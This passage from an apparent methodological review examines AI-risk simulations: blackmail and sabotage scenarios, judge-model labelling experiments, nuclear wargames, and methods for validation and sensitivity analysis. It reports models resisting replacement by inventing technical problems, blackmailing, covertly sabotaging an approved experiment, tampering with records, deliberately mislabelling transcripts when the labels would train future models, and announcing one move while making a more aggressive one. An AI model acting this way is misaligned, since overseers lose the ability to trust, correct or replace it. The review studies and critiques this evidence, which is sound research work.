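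The effect of a sentence can also depend on the rest of the prompt. Nostalgebraist, a pseudonymous writer who had harshly criticised the study, rewrote the threat-only scenario to make it more realistic. In this version, the company was switching one of its products to a competitor's model, and the staff behaved more professionally. Claude Opus 4 blackmailed in only 1 of 30 runs, but it still tried to prevent the switch in about half of the runs, for example by inventing technical problems.

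Nostalgebraist then deleted an instruction that told the model to consider what its situation implied for "your ability to continue pursuing your goals". In the rewritten scenario, the model then showed no signs of self-preservation in any of ten runs. In the original scenario, the blackmail continued without that line, as Lynch had also reported. The instruction's effect therefore depended on the scenario, and testing it in only one version would have been misleading.

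### What happened with newer models?

In 2026, independent researchers reran the scenarios on 22 models from nine developers, with 100 runs per condition. They tested the baseline wording and up to four alternatives. One included safety instructions, one said a compliance team would review the model's actions, one said no human would review them, and a "permissive" one said all strategies were acceptable, including the use of personal information.

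GPT-4.1 blackmailed in 91% of baseline runs, 71% of runs when told about the compliance team, and 9% with the safety instructions. The wording hardly changed how other models behaved. DeepSeek Chat went from 72% to 74% when the researchers added the safety instructions. Qwen 2.5 7B never blackmailed anyone at baseline but leaked documents in 49% of runs. The effect of mentioning a compliance team is hard to interpret, because a model may behave better to avoid getting caught or may take the sentence as an instruction to behave.

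Five recent models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, scored 0% or 1% under every wording tested. Better training probably explains part of this, and Anthropic has reported progress on the same scenarios. But Claude Sonnet 4.6, another of the five, explicitly identified the scenario as a test. The prompts had also been public since 2025, so newer models could have learned about them in training. These low scores are therefore weaker evidence of safety than similar scores on an unfamiliar scenario would be.

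Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, therefore looked for new failures. They wrote simulated deployments, had an AI auditor run them with the model under test, and kept searching until they found convincing examples. They then ran each finished scenario 20 times per model. In one scenario, an AI research agent objects to an experiment that its team has approved. Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly sabotaged the experiment in 11 of 20 runs. Of the 11 other models, only Kimi K2.6 acted covertly, in one run.

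Twenty runs leave a lot of uncertainty, with a 95% interval for Gemini from 34% to 74%. Lynch and colleagues give a more basic reason not to rank the models. They developed the scenario mainly against Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. Tuning a scenario on a model doesn't guarantee a high rate, though. They also developed a fraud scenario largely against Opus 4.5, but that model tampered with company records in only 2 of 20 runs, while DeepSeek V4 did so in all 20.

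Their best-controlled experiment asked models to act as judges. Each judge read a transcript in which another AI had refused an instruction, and had to label it compliant or non-compliant. The correct label was always non-compliant. Only the stated use of the labels changed:

| Stated use of the labels | Wrong labels, Claude Mythos Preview | Wrong labels, Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| "Non-compliant" examples will train future models not to behave this way | 85.6% | 74.4% |
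| "Compliant" examples will be used that way instead | 16.7% | 3.3% |

The transcripts were the same in both rows, so the stated consequence must have caused the difference. This is much stronger evidence about why the models acted that way than a single high rate. The size of the effect still depends on the set-up. The researchers chose transcripts about AI welfare and surveillance, subjects on which Claude models often take a moral position. When they defined "non-compliant" more strictly, Mythos Preview's rate fell from 85.6% to 6.7%, mostly because it declined to give a label.

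Even the token limit affected the results. Opus 4.8 gave the wrong label in 74.4% of calls with a budget of 32,000 tokens, but in only 50.0% with 10,000, because some of its answers ran out of tokens before reaching a label.

### Are the controls good enough?

Summerfield and colleagues, who compared research on AI scheming with the ape-language experiments, also argue that many of these studies lack a proper hypothesis and control condition. The studies often report that models sometimes fall short of perfect behaviour, but perfect behaviour is a poor null hypothesis because randomness and ordinary mistakes will produce some failures without any bad intent. One study of chess-playing models counted unexpected moves as possible attempts to "hack" the game because they might be meant to confuse the opponent, though they might also just be bad moves.

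Summerfield and colleagues also suspect that the cover story makes many results sound worse than they are. If a model was instructed to recommend one dessert, learned that another was better, and wavered between them, nobody would be alarmed. They argue that many scheming studies have the same structure, with shutdown or sabotage in place of dessert. They also object that the blackmail study's scenario ruled out other ways of reaching the goal and put strong pressure on the model, so it reveals little about how often models would do such things in less contrived situations.

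The point about missing controls applies only partly to the blackmail study. Anthropic ran a control condition, and the absence of blackmail there shows that the models were not just reacting to the discovery of an affair. But the study had no comparison for the feature that Summerfield and colleagues criticise most, the researchers' attempt to close off every harmless route. All the main results come from scenarios built this way. Reopening one route, for instance by making the chief executive reachable, would show how much of the blackmail depends on having no alternative. Anthropic reports that models preferred ethical means when these were available.

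Evan Hubinger of Anthropic answered similar complaints soon after the study appeared. As thezvi recounts, Hubinger argued that the study was meant to find situations where models act in seriously harmful ways despite their safety training. Developers don't want a model to blackmail anyone even in an unrealistic scenario, so a single clear case shows the training failed. Hubinger agreed that more realistic scenarios would be better and described the work as one step in a search for them.

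This is a good defence of the claim that the behaviour can occur, but it does not justify reading the percentages as estimates of real-world risk. Hubinger did not argue for that reading, and Anthropic's report warns against it. The two sides disagree less than the tone of the debate suggests, because Summerfield and colleagues also accept that the scenarios show models can produce harmful behaviour. They mainly object to conclusions about how inclined models are to do it.

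Other defenders argue that contrived scenarios are useful for mapping which framings lead to which behaviour. This supports comparisons between conditions, provided that researchers vary the framing systematically and report the framings that had no effect. A single tuned prompt shows only how a model behaves under one framing. One suggestion from the same side of the debate is to measure how long it takes people to get a model to misbehave, so that the search for a successful prompt also produces evidence. Hundreds of attempts for one model and three for another would be a meaningful difference, and researchers would only need to count their attempts.

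### Payne's nuclear crisis games

In nuclear crisis simulations, the researcher writes the rules that decide who wins as well as the story. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers in 21 games, with a total of 329 turns. In each turn, both sides assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement.

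The models chose from a 30-step escalation ladder, adapted from one the strategist Herman Kahn devised in the 1960s. The 30 steps are eight kinds of concession, a return to the status quo, 11 diplomatic, economic and conventional military steps, and ten nuclear ones. Each step has a number, from −95 (complete surrender) to 1,000 (strategic nuclear war), but the models saw only verbal descriptions.

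Nine games had no deadline beyond a limit of 40 turns. The other 12 had a deadline of 12 to 20 turns, when the side with more territory won unless one side had already won outright. Excluding games against itself, GPT-5.2 lost all four games without a deadline and won six of eight with one. The median of its highest step in each game rose from 175 (moving tactical nuclear weapons forward) to 900. Claude won all six games without a deadline but only two of six with one, though its median highest step stayed around 850. Payne concludes that a model that seems restrained in one time frame may be dangerous in another, so safety tests should cover both.

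The sample is small. Against Claude, GPT-5.2 lost all three games without a deadline and won all three with one. If the deadline made no difference, three wins in six games would still all fall in the same condition, with or without a deadline, 10% of the time.

A larger problem is that the games with deadlines also had different stories. Payne acknowledges in a footnote that the design cannot fully separate the effect of the deadline from that of the story, but argues that the deadline is the more likely cause because each model behaved fairly consistently across scenarios. Payne also breaks down GPT-5.2's games by scenario, which allows a rough check.

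| Scenario | Deadline | What the scenario text contains about nuclear weapons | GPT-5.2's highest step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alliance test | None | Nothing | 125–250 |
| Power transition | None | Nothing | 175–450 |
| Resource race | 15 turns | Nothing | 450–725 |
| Standoff | 12 turns | Both sides have nuclear forces close by, and conventional forces may not be decisive | 850–950 |
| Regime survival | 20 turns | The nuclear taboo exists for good reason, but "all options must be considered" | 725–1,000 |
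| First strike | 15 turns | Survival requires "decisive nuclear action" before the opponent attacks | 950–1,000 |

The resource race is the only scenario with a deadline and no mention of nuclear weapons. GPT-5.2 escalated further there than in the open-ended games, which supports Payne's interpretation. It escalated further still in the three scenarios that mention nuclear weapons, so the text probably contributed too. This evidence is only suggestive, because each scenario with a deadline was played only twice. Running each story with and without its deadline would be a much better test.

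### How the rules reward escalation

In Payne's game, the side that chooses the higher step gains territory in proportion to the gap between the two numbers, and a large enough lead wins outright. Both sides lose forces in heavy fighting, but restraint gains no territory. Some of the main findings are roughly what one would expect from these rules. GPT-5.2 lost games because of its restraint, and no model chose any of the eight concessions. Payne finds the lack of concessions "somewhat alarming" and suggests that training may make models unable to back down. That might be true, but in this game a concession mostly moves a player closer to defeat. Running a version that rewards mutual restraint could help distinguish between the two explanations.

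A random accident rule also affected the most dramatic result. Whenever a side chose a nuclear step, there was a 5% to 15% chance that the game would raise it by one to three steps. Payne reports that GPT-5.2 reached strategic nuclear war in two of its 14 games, both times because this rule raised its choices, which were steps worth 725 and 950. Without the rule, its rate of strategic nuclear war would have been zero instead of 14%.

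### How the numbers on the ladder affect the score

The researcher assigns the numbers on an escalation ladder rather than measuring them. Suppose two models each play four turns. Model A fights an all-out conventional war in every turn (100 on Payne's ladder). Model B makes formal diplomatic protests in three turns (3 each) and carries out a tactical nuclear strike in the other (450). Which model is more escalatory?

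| Way of scoring | Model A | Model B | Higher score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of Payne's values | 100 | 114.75 | B |
| The same, with the nuclear strike worth 380 | 100 | 97.25 | A |
| Average number of steps above the status quo | 11 | 4.75 | A |
| Share of turns with nuclear use | 0% | 25% | B |

All four scores are defensible, and neither model's behaviour changes from row to row. The order of the first two rows reverses when the strike is worth less than 391, and no theory of war determines how much the strike should be worth.

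Payne's main results mostly avoid this problem, because they use the highest step reached or whether a model crossed a threshold, which depend on the order of the steps but not on the distances between them. Other findings do depend on the distances. For example, Payne counts an action as matching the announced intention if the two are within 50 points. Near the bottom of the ladder, very different actions can fall within that range, so a state that announces limited sanctions (20) and then exchanges artillery fire (60) is counted as matching. From 175 up, a difference of one step is enough to break the match, except between the top two steps.

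This complicates Payne's conclusion that Claude built trust at low stakes and exploited it at high ones. Claude's actions matched its announcements 84% of the time at low levels, but exceeded them in 60% to 70% of cases at higher levels. If those figures use the same 50-point rule, the scale would produce some of the contrast even if Claude were equally honest throughout. Grouping moves by how aggressive they turned out to be also adds to the contrast, because the most aggressive actions are the most likely to exceed whatever Claude announced. Claude may still have been deceptive, but measuring the gap between announcement and action in steps rather than points would be a fairer test.

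### Do other nuclear simulations agree?

Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) deliberately varied the questions in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*. International relations experts wrote 151 scenarios, 76 of them about escalation in a crisis. The researchers changed which country was making the decision, added or removed framing sentences, shuffled the answer options and asked eight models every question five times, producing about 380,000 responses.

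All five answers from a model matched for only 43% of the escalation questions. For 24%, a model chose a nuclear threat or nuclear strike in some runs and a non-nuclear option in others. A study that asked each question only once could therefore report very different advice from the same model by chance.

The choice of country mattered more than the framing. On average, models chose a nuclear threat or strike in 31% of responses when advising North Korea and about 10% when advising the United States. Jensen and colleagues note that some of this difference may be appropriate, since countries have different nuclear doctrines. Telling models that the country's survival was at stake and that a strategic nuclear strike was possible increased the rate by 8.3 percentage points for DeepSeek and by about 4 for GPT-5.2 and GLM. It had no significant effect on the other five models.

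GPT-5.2 also played in Payne's games, where its behavior changed far more between scenarios. The deadline may have been the main cause, or small shifts may have built up over many turns as each side reacted to the other. The two studies differ in too many ways to tell which explanation is right.

The two studies also seem to disagree about how readily models use nuclear weapons. Payne reports tactical nuclear use in 95% of games, while every model in the benchmark chose nuclear use in fewer than 2% of escalation responses. Part of this gap arises because Payne counts whole games and the benchmark counts single responses. Payne's games averaged about 16 turns with two players, or roughly 31 decisions. If each decision independently had a 2% chance of nuclear use, 47% of games would include nuclear use at least once. The remaining difference could come from the rules, the stories or the way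 the models responded to each other.

Jensen and colleagues also checked whether their fixed options forced models into choices they would otherwise have avoided, which is the main complaint about the blackmail scenario. When they reran a sample of questions with "None of the above" as an extra choice, models chose it in 19% of escalation responses. Across all the subjects covered, most of the alternatives the models proposed resembled one of the original options with conditions attached. That is reassuring for this benchmark, and the check is easy enough for other studies to copy.

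Elbaum and Panter (2025), in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, reran an earlier wargame that had raised alarm about escalation. In the game, a language model plays eight countries over 14 simulated days, and each action has a score from −2 for de-escalation to 60 for a nuclear attack. They used a small model, Mistral-7B, and ran each setting ten times.

| Setting | Average escalation score | Change |
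|---|---|---|
| Temperature 1.0, original prompt | 6.37 | |
| Temperature 0.5 | 3.96 | −38% |
| Temperature 0.01 | 3.33 | −48% |
| Prompt to weigh goals against the risk of provoking others | 4.61 | −28% |
| Prompt to consider de-escalation strategies | 2.76 | −57% |

Elbaum and Panter conclude that simple measures can control escalation and that calls to restrict language models in national security are premature. The results support the first conclusion for this model and this game. The percentages depend on the scoring scale, but counts of actions also show less escalation, with violent escalation falling by more than 80% at the lowest temperature and with the de-escalation prompt. However, Summerfield and colleagues' objection applies here in reverse. A model that escalates less after being told to think about de-escalation may just be following instructions, and someone else could write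 a prompt that pushes it to escalate more.

The temperature result is harder to dismiss, because temperature gives the model no hint about which behaviour the researcher wants. The earlier wargame used a temperature of 1.0 for all but one of its models. If those models respond to temperature as Mistral-7B does, a lower setting would have made the original findings look considerably less alarming.

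## What does simulation science ask for before a model's output counts as evidence?

A simulation can give a wrong answer because its code has a bug, because someone tuned it until it gave the expected output, or because it leaves out something that matters in reality. Modelers in ecology, economics and statistics have developed checks for these faults. Some need real data for comparison, which AI risk researchers often lack, but others need only the simulation itself.

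### Verification

Verification means checking that the code does what the description says. In *Exploring Causal Mechanisms with Generative Agent-Based Models*, Liu, Shang and colleagues (2026) simulated a neighbourhood in which language models played households that could decide to move. When the researchers read the logs by hand, they found that the program had failed to move some households that had decided to leave. Someone who saw only the departure figures might have concluded that the households were reluctant to go. The team fixed the program, added an automatic check for the fault and repeated the affected runs. The chosen settings passed every check after three rounds of verification.

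Checking a simulation against algebra can also reveal bugs. In a short AI race with a large prize and a speed advantage of 1.5, unsafe development should stop outperforming safe development at a disaster risk of about 78%. If a simulation of the same race puts that threshold at 60%, the program probably has a mistake. Passing this check would show only that the program follows the model's rules, not that real developers behave like the simulated ones.

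### Calibration and validation

Calibration sets a simulation's parameters so that its output matches known data. Validation compares the output with data or patterns that were not used to set the parameters. Researchers need to keep the two separate because an observation supports a model only if it would have been less likely had the model been wrong. If they adjust a flexible model until it matches a pattern, they will probably get a match whether or not the model is right.

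Domingos and Han fitted the strength of selection in their imitation model to the choices people made in the race experiment, so the model's match to those choices is weak evidence for the model. Likewise, a team that raises the prize in a race until two risk conditions give different results can't cite that difference as support for the simulation, because the team chose the prize to produce it.

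A good fit also doesn't show that the parameters are right, since different sets of values can fit the same data equally well. For example, suppose that a share r of developers always cut corners, and that the rest do so with probability q in each round. The overall rate of unsafe development is then r + (1 − r)q. If the real rate is 60%, all four rows of this table fit it perfectly.

| Always unsafe (r) | Others' chance of being unsafe (q) | Unsafe in a given round | Unsafe in two rounds running | Unsafe in a given round after a policy halves q |
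|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 60% | 60% | 36% | 30% |
| 20% | 50% | 60% | 40% | 40% |
| 50% | 20% | 60% | 52% | 55% |
| 60% | 0% | 60% | 60% | 60% |

The policy halves unsafe development in the top row and has no effect in the bottom row. A researcher who calibrated only to the 60% figure could therefore report almost any effect up to 30 percentage points. *Passing Coarse Marginal Checks Can Be Cheap* (2026) describes a similar problem with panels of simulated people: their overall answers can look right while estimates of their response to a treatment remain imprecise.

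Another pattern narrows the choice. If 40% of developers are unsafe in two rounds in a row, only r = 20% and q = 50% fit both figures. The model then predicts that 30% will be unsafe in three rounds in a row. Nobody used that figure to set r or q, so checking it is a real test of the model. The patterns have to be independent, though. Learning that 40% of developers are safe in a given round adds nothing, because it follows from 60% being unsafe.

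Zhao, Li and Shirado (2026), in *Model Capacity Frontier*, show that checking a model against a single pattern can hide large errors. They simulated about 12,300 people leaving a university ceremony in a stadium and compared the results with video from two years. They separately scored how well the simulation matched the number of people in one part of the stadium over time, where people stood and which way they walked. In the conventional model, people stayed seated for a while and then walked to the nearest exit. Under all 512 settings the researchers tried, the simulated crowd walked, on average, more than 90 degrees away from the observed direction. Tuning couldn't fix this because the model had the wrong rule for how people choose exits.

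When a language model chose the destinations instead, the directions improved but the timing got worse in 15 of 16 matched settings. The old model had matched the timing partly because everyone in it got stuck at the nearest exits. In reality, people lingered to meet their families and take photographs. Adding that behaviour improved the timing in all 16 settings, but Zhao and colleagues already had the same two years of video when they added it. They plan to test the final model on the 2027 ceremony, which will be a much better check.

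### What two reporting standards bring into the open

The ODD protocol (Overview, Design concepts, Details) is a standard way to describe agent-based models, which simulate many individuals and their interactions. As *VISA* (2026) explains, the overview covers the model's purpose, its variables and scales, and the order of events. The design concepts include general ideas such as emergence, where a group pattern arises from individual behaviour. The details cover the starting state, any input data and the submodels, which contain the rules for each process.

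Authors who fill all this in have to disclose choices that readers could otherwise miss. One such choice is the starting state. The starting estimates of pricing programs, for example, can lock two sellers into high prices. *The ODD protocol for describing agent-based and other simulation models* (Grimm, Railsback and colleagues, 2020) updated the standard and changed its opening element from "Purpose" to "Purpose and patterns". In the accompanying template, *Supplementary file S1* (Grimm and Ayllón, 2020), authors name the patterns they use to judge whether the model is realistic enough for its purpose. A reader can then ask whether the authors also tuned the model to those patterns.

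ODD works less well when the agents are language models, because their behaviour comes from a prompt, not a rule the authors can write out. In *ODD+LLM*, Downes, Milletich and Hirst (2026) propose extra entries for the exact prompt, what the agent remembers, how the program turns the agent's answer into an action, and what happens when that step fails.

To show why this matters, Downes and colleagues rebuilt a published game in which 24 agents try to settle on one of two letters. The original prompt told the model to act as an outside observer predicting a player's choice. With that prompt, 7 of 20 runs settled on the letter M. When the prompt addressed the model as the player, all 20 did, and about three times faster. With six other changes, such as to the format of the agent's memory, between 6 and 11 of 20 runs settled on M, which is within the range of chance. Downes and colleagues used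 a different language model from the original study, so their findings don't cast doubt on its result. The original paper did state the instruction, but someone rebuilding the game could easily have overlooked it.

*Using simulation studies to evaluate statistical methods* (Morris, White and Crowther, 2019) introduced ADEMP, a structure for simulations that compare statistical methods. The structure adapts fairly easily to simulations of AI risk.

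| Element | What authors have to state | Possible entry for an AI race |
|---|---|---|
| Aims | The specific question | Does a higher risk of disaster make developers safer? |
| Data-generating mechanisms | How the simulation produces data, which factors vary and why they take those values | Payoffs, speeds and number of rounds, with a reason for each |
| Estimands | The quantity that the study tries to estimate | The difference in unsafe choices between two risk levels |
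| Methods | What the study compares | Two risk levels, or several language models |
| Performance measures | How the authors summarise the results, and with what random error | The share of unsafe choices, with its standard error |

The estimand may be the most useful entry for staged scenarios. A team that reports blackmail in 96% of runs would have to state whether it is estimating the rate in that one scenario or in a wider class of situations.

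In *Simulation Studies for Methodological Research in Psychology*, Siepe, Bartoš and colleagues (2024) repeat White and colleagues' advice to decide beforehand what size of difference would matter. They also treat runs in which a method gives no result as missing data, which authors should count and explain. With a language model, refusals and unreadable answers would be missing data. Leaving them out can change a comparison, particularly if they are more common in one condition.

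Neither standard can show that a value is sensible, because an author could describe a race with an absurdly large prize in perfect detail. But the standards make it easier for someone else to notice that the value is absurd.

### Tuning on the baseline alone

For a team that wants to avoid floor and ceiling effects without choosing its own result, the most useful procedure is to settle the free parameters before running the treatment:

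1. Write down which settings may change, which values to try and what the baseline must show.
2. Run only the baseline, fix any bugs and choose the settings.
3. Freeze the settings.
4. Run the treatment, with a fresh set of baseline runs for comparison.

Liu and colleagues did this in four simulated worlds. The neighbourhood had 32 homes, and the outcome was the gap between the rates at which white and Black households left. The researchers wanted to know how this gap would change if they added one sentence to every household's profile, for example that the family would rather not live where most neighbours were from another group.

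The researchers first tested the neighbourhood without any such sentence, running six baselines for each setting. When households could choose as many actions as they liked, they mostly chatted and did chores, and a household decided to move in only one of the six runs. When households had to pick a single action, at least one decided to move in every run. The researchers kept the single-action rule because the gap can't change if nobody moves. They required an average of about seven departures per run, but not a gap of any particular size.

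After freezing the settings, they tested eight sentences on four language models, each time against a new baseline. Every half-year, 5.8% of White households and 3.4% of Black households left, a gap of 2.4 points. The sentence about not wanting to be in the minority widened the gap to 6.0 points. Across all four worlds, 12 of 23 sentences had an effect in the predicted direction, with a 90% interval that excluded zero. If none of the sentences had an effect, about one would pass that test by chance.

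The team had seen none of these effects while tuning, with one partial exception. In one of the worlds, players could contribute money to a shared project. When the researchers told players during tuning to maximise their earnings, contributions fell almost to zero, so the researchers switched to a neutral instruction. They later tested a sentence instructing players to take the option that left them with the most credits. It had by far the largest effect, cutting the share of decisions to contribute by 78.6 percentage points. The effect is real, but it was predictable from the baseline runs.

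At baseline, players contributed in 84.8% of decisions, so a sentence could lower that figure by up to 84.8 points but raise it by only 15.2. The best sentence for encouraging contributions added 12.0 points, about four fifths of the possible increase. Comparing 12.0 with 78.6 would make that sentence look much weaker than it was.

Liu and colleagues call this stage calibration, but they did not fit the worlds to human data. In the contribution game, people in the original experiment kept contributing when they could punish each other, while the language models' contributions declined. The procedure protects the comparison between conditions but does not test whether the simulated players resemble people. The researchers also included only models whose baselines left room for change (four of the 12 they screened for the neighbourhood), so the results may not apply to the others.

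Baseline tuning is harder when the behaviour never occurs without the treatment. Anthropic's models never blackmailed anyone in the control condition, so the blackmail rate there can't be used to choose settings. A team could still use the control runs to check that the model reads the relevant emails, understands them and can send messages, and then make no further changes to the scenario.

### What identical arms can reveal

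An A/A test runs an experiment with the same condition in both arms, so any difference between them is spurious. With 200 runs per arm and an outcome that occurs half the time, the difference should be within about 10 percentage points in 95% of tests. Larger differences in well over 5% of tests suggest a fault, such as a program that assigns different kinds of agents to each arm.

In *Can AI Agents Simulate A/B Test Outcomes?*, Hut and Masoero (2026) use identical arms for a slightly different purpose. They simulated 67 past marketing experiments from a large online shop, each with 1,000 language-model agents based on real customers. The agents reacted far more strongly than the customers had, and the average error was several times the size of a typical real effect.

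To correct this, Hut and Masoero showed the original advert in both arms and used the simulator to predict what customers had done before the experiment. They already knew the answer, so they could fit a curve that converted the simulator's exaggerated activity into realistic levels. They then applied the curve to the simulated experiment. In the 16 experiments where they tried this, the squared error, excluding the part due to noise in the real results, fell about 77-fold.

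That is a large improvement, but it doesn't show that the simulator can predict which advert is better. The real effects were mostly close to zero, so shrinking every estimate towards zero would reduce the error even if the estimates contained no information. Before correction, the simulator got the direction right in 70% of the 67 experiments. Always guessing that the new advert would do better would have scored 57%. Two runs of the same real experiment would agree on direction only 69% of the time, so it is hard to distinguish a good simulator from a poor one with these data. Hut and Masoero conclude that the 70% is not clear evidence of skill.

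A correction from one setting may not suit another. Persson (2026), in *Statistical Foundations of LLM-based A/B Testing*, found the opposite error in data from the media site Upworthy, where raw language-model outputs recovered only 39% of the effect on people. Calibrating the outputs to human responses closed the gap.

An A/A test, in which both groups get the same text, also can't reveal a problem that the treatment itself introduces. For example, *The Illusion of Intervention* (2026) examines whether changing the treatment also changes the kind of person a language model simulates. The paper therefore asks the simulated users about their income, education, religion and other traits, and adjusts for the differences.

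### What if there is no history to match?

Many AI risks have no historical data to calibrate models against. No AI race has yet ended in the kind of disaster that race models describe, and waiting for one in order to validate a model would defeat the purpose of the research. Strictly requiring validation would rule out simulations in the cases where people most need a warning.

Researchers sometimes choose arbitrary settings even when data is available. Morris and colleagues found that 69 of 97 simulations of statistical methods based their parameter values on no data, in a field where real datasets are plentiful. Researchers who can't check a whole simulation can often check its parts. For an AI race, they could measure how long safety tests delay a product, or whether companies copy more successful rivals. But a simulation can be wrong even when its parts are based on data. Zhao and colleagues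 took their ranges for walking speed and spacing from research on pedestrians and measurements of the event, and their first model still sent the crowd the wrong way.

Researchers can also check a simulation against smaller cases that have already happened. A pricing simulation should reproduce some known market, and a nuclear crisis game should produce plausible behaviour in a past crisis. In *LLM-Based Social Simulations Require a Boundary*, Wu, Peng and colleagues (2026) argue that researchers without complete data should compare their simulations with whatever evidence exists. They recommend checking the spread of behaviour as well as the average. In a number-guessing game, for example, GPT-4 favoured the same popular numbers as people but chose other numbers much less often than people did.

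Past events are a weaker test for language models, because their training data may describe what happened. Wu and colleagues warn that removing names and other identifying details may not solve this, because a model can sometimes still identify the event. Predicting an event that hasn't happened yet avoids the problem, but researchers have to wait for the outcome.

When none of this is possible, researchers can reasonably present their results as conditional on stated assumptions. The economist Thomas Schelling's model of segregation showed that mild preferences about neighbours can divide a mixed community, without reproducing any particular town. Similarly, the race model of Han and colleagues supports the claim that if skipping precautions makes developers 50% faster and the prize is large, regulation helps when the risk of disaster is between 33% and 78%.

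A conditional claim like this is easy to misuse if the abstract or press release leaves out the assumptions. It is also little use to readers who reject those assumptions, unless they can substitute their own. The race model's formulas let them do that, for instance by entering a different speed advantage. If a paper reports a simulation at only one set of parameter values, those readers can't see what would follow from their own assumptions.

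## What can sensitivity analysis show about a chosen setting?

Sensitivity analysis measures how much a simulation's output changes as its inputs vary over stated ranges. It can show whether a finding depends on the combination of settings the researchers chose, and which settings matter most. Uncertainty analysis, which is often confused with it, gives only the overall spread of results. For example, an uncertainty analysis of a simulated AI race might show that between 20% and 80% of developers cut corners. A sensitivity analysis might trace most of that spread to the assumed speed advantage.

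### Changing one input at a time

The simplest method is to start from the chosen setting and change one input at a time, returning each to its original value before changing the next. With ten inputs, each tried at a low and a high value, this takes 21 runs including the starting point. The results are easy to interpret because any change in the output must come from the one input that differs from the starting point.

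Varying one input at a time shows only what happens near one point. Suppose a simulation's output is Y = X₁ × X₂, where each input is equally likely to take any value from −1 to 1. If the researcher starts at the centre, where both inputs are 0, raising either one to 1 leaves the output at 0. The researcher would conclude that neither input matters, although the output can be anything from −1 to 1. Starting from X₁ = X₂ = 1 would have made both look very important. Likewise, the effect of one instruction in the blackmail scenario depended on the rest of the prompt.

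Changing one input at a time explores a smaller share of the possible combinations as the number of inputs grows. Saltelli, Aleksankina and colleagues (2019) illustrate this in *Why so many published sensitivity analyses are false* with a cube that contains every combination of three inputs. Changing one input at a time from the centre never leaves the largest sphere that fits inside the cube, and that sphere fills about half of it. With ten inputs, the equivalent sphere fills only 0.25% of the space.

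### Morris screening

In 1991, the statistician Max Morris proposed an improvement that takes little computation. The researcher picks a random starting point and changes one input by a set step, then changes the next input without resetting the first, and continues until every input has changed once. Each change gives an "elementary effect", which is the change in output divided by the size of the step. The researcher then repeats the procedure from other random starting points.

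The average size of an input's effects, ignoring sign, shows how important the input is. The standard deviation of the effects shows whether the input's influence varies across the input space, either because the response is curved or because the input interacts with others.

In the product example, the elementary effect of X₁ is the value of X₂ at that point. These effects average zero, but their average absolute value is 0.5 and their standard deviation is about 0.58. Morris screening therefore detects an influence that the one-at-a-time method missed. It is good for finding inputs that a researcher can ignore, but it doesn't measure what share of the variation each input causes.

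### Variance-based (Sobol) analysis

Variance-based analysis, developed by the mathematician Ilya Sobol, does measure those shares. The first-order index of an input is

S_i = Var(E[Y | X_i]) / Var(Y)

To calculate the index, the researcher fixes X_i at one value, averages the output over the other inputs, and repeats this for many values of X_i. The index is the variance of those averages divided by the total variance of the output. If the inputs are independent, it is the share of the variance that learning the true value of X_i would remove, on average.

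The total index also includes every interaction that involves the input:

S_Ti = E[Var(Y | all inputs except X_i)] / Var(Y)

The researcher fixes every input except X_i, measures how much the output still varies, and averages that variation over the possible values of the other inputs.

In the product example, X₂ averages zero, so the average output is zero for every value of X₁. The first-order index of X₁ is therefore 0, and by symmetry so is that of X₂. Each input has a variance of 1/3, so the variance of Y is 1/3 × 1/3 = 1/9. With X₂ fixed, the variance of Y is X₂²/3, which also averages 1/9. The total index is therefore 1 for X₁ and, by symmetry, for X₂. All the variation comes from the interaction between the inputs, which a researcher who reported only first-order indices would miss.

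| Method | Result for X₁ in the product example | Typical runs with ten inputs |
|---|---|---|
| One at a time, from the centre | No effect | 21 |
| Morris, 20 starting points | Average size of effect 0.5, standard deviation 0.58 | 220 |
| Sobol, 1,000 base samples | First-order index 0, total index 1 | 12,000 |

Twelve thousand runs are trivial for a race model with a formula. In a staged scenario, a team may need 100 responses to estimate a single blackmail rate, so the same analysis would take 1.2 million responses. Morris screening would take 22,000, which is still a lot for long tasks but might be feasible for short ones.

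### Analysing the effect as well as the output

Most conclusions in simulation papers on AI risk are about a difference between conditions, so the quantity to analyse is D(θ), the treatment effect at setting θ. The inputs that most affect the raw output may be quite different from those that most affect D(θ).

Suppose that a share A of developers cut corners without a new safety rule, and A − B do so with it. Neither value is known, but A could be anywhere from 10% to 70% and B anywhere from −5 to 15 points. If a team runs a sensitivity analysis on the share of developers who cut corners under the rule, A accounts for 90% of the variance and B for 10%. The team might reasonably treat B as minor and fix it at its midpoint of 5 points. But the effect of the rule is −B, so B accounts for all the variation in the effect. Fixing B would hide that the rule increases corner-cutting in a quarter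 of cases.

More generally, Saltelli and colleagues advise analysing the question the model is meant to answer. In practice, a team should run both conditions at every setting it samples. Using the same random seed for both can help, because some of the random error then cancels out.

### Searching for the point where a conclusion flips

A researcher can also look directly for the parameter value at which D(θ) changes sign. With one parameter, they can find a value on each side of this threshold and repeatedly halve the gap between them. Readers can then judge whether the true value might be on the other side of the threshold from the chosen setting. The value of 391 points for a nuclear strike on Payne's escalation ladder was a threshold of this kind.

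When a simulation has several parameters, researchers can search for the smallest combined change that reverses the conclusion. They then put as much effort into overturning their finding as they put into tuning the simulation to show a visible difference. Failing to find a reversal is reassuring only if the search was thorough.

METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), a research note by Thomas Kwa, includes this kind of search. METR measures AI capabilities, and Kwa's eight-parameter model forecasts when AI will do 99% of AI research and development work. Kwa varied each parameter in turn while drawing the others at random from their ranges, which avoids the main weakness of the one-at-a-time method.

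Two parameters had large effects. The first was how much more efficient AI software must become to raise automation from 50% to 73%. The median date stayed before 2036 unless this required more than a 37-fold improvement, a threshold well inside Kwa's assumed range of about 4-fold to 67-fold. The second was how quickly software improvements become harder to find. Setting this near the top of its range delayed the median only to 2034. A reader who rejects Kwa's central estimates can therefore still see roughly what would change the conclusion.

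### How often do researchers do this properly?

Saltelli and colleagues reviewed highly cited papers from 2012 to 2017 that focused on sensitivity analysis, taking up to 20 from each of 19 fields. Of the 280 papers they kept, 41% used a global method, such as Morris or Sobol analysis, which explores the whole range of inputs. Another 34% changed one input at a time, and the rest had no sensitivity analysis or didn't describe it clearly. Changing one input at a time is adequate for a linear model, but 61% of the models were clearly nonlinear and only 7% were clearly linear.

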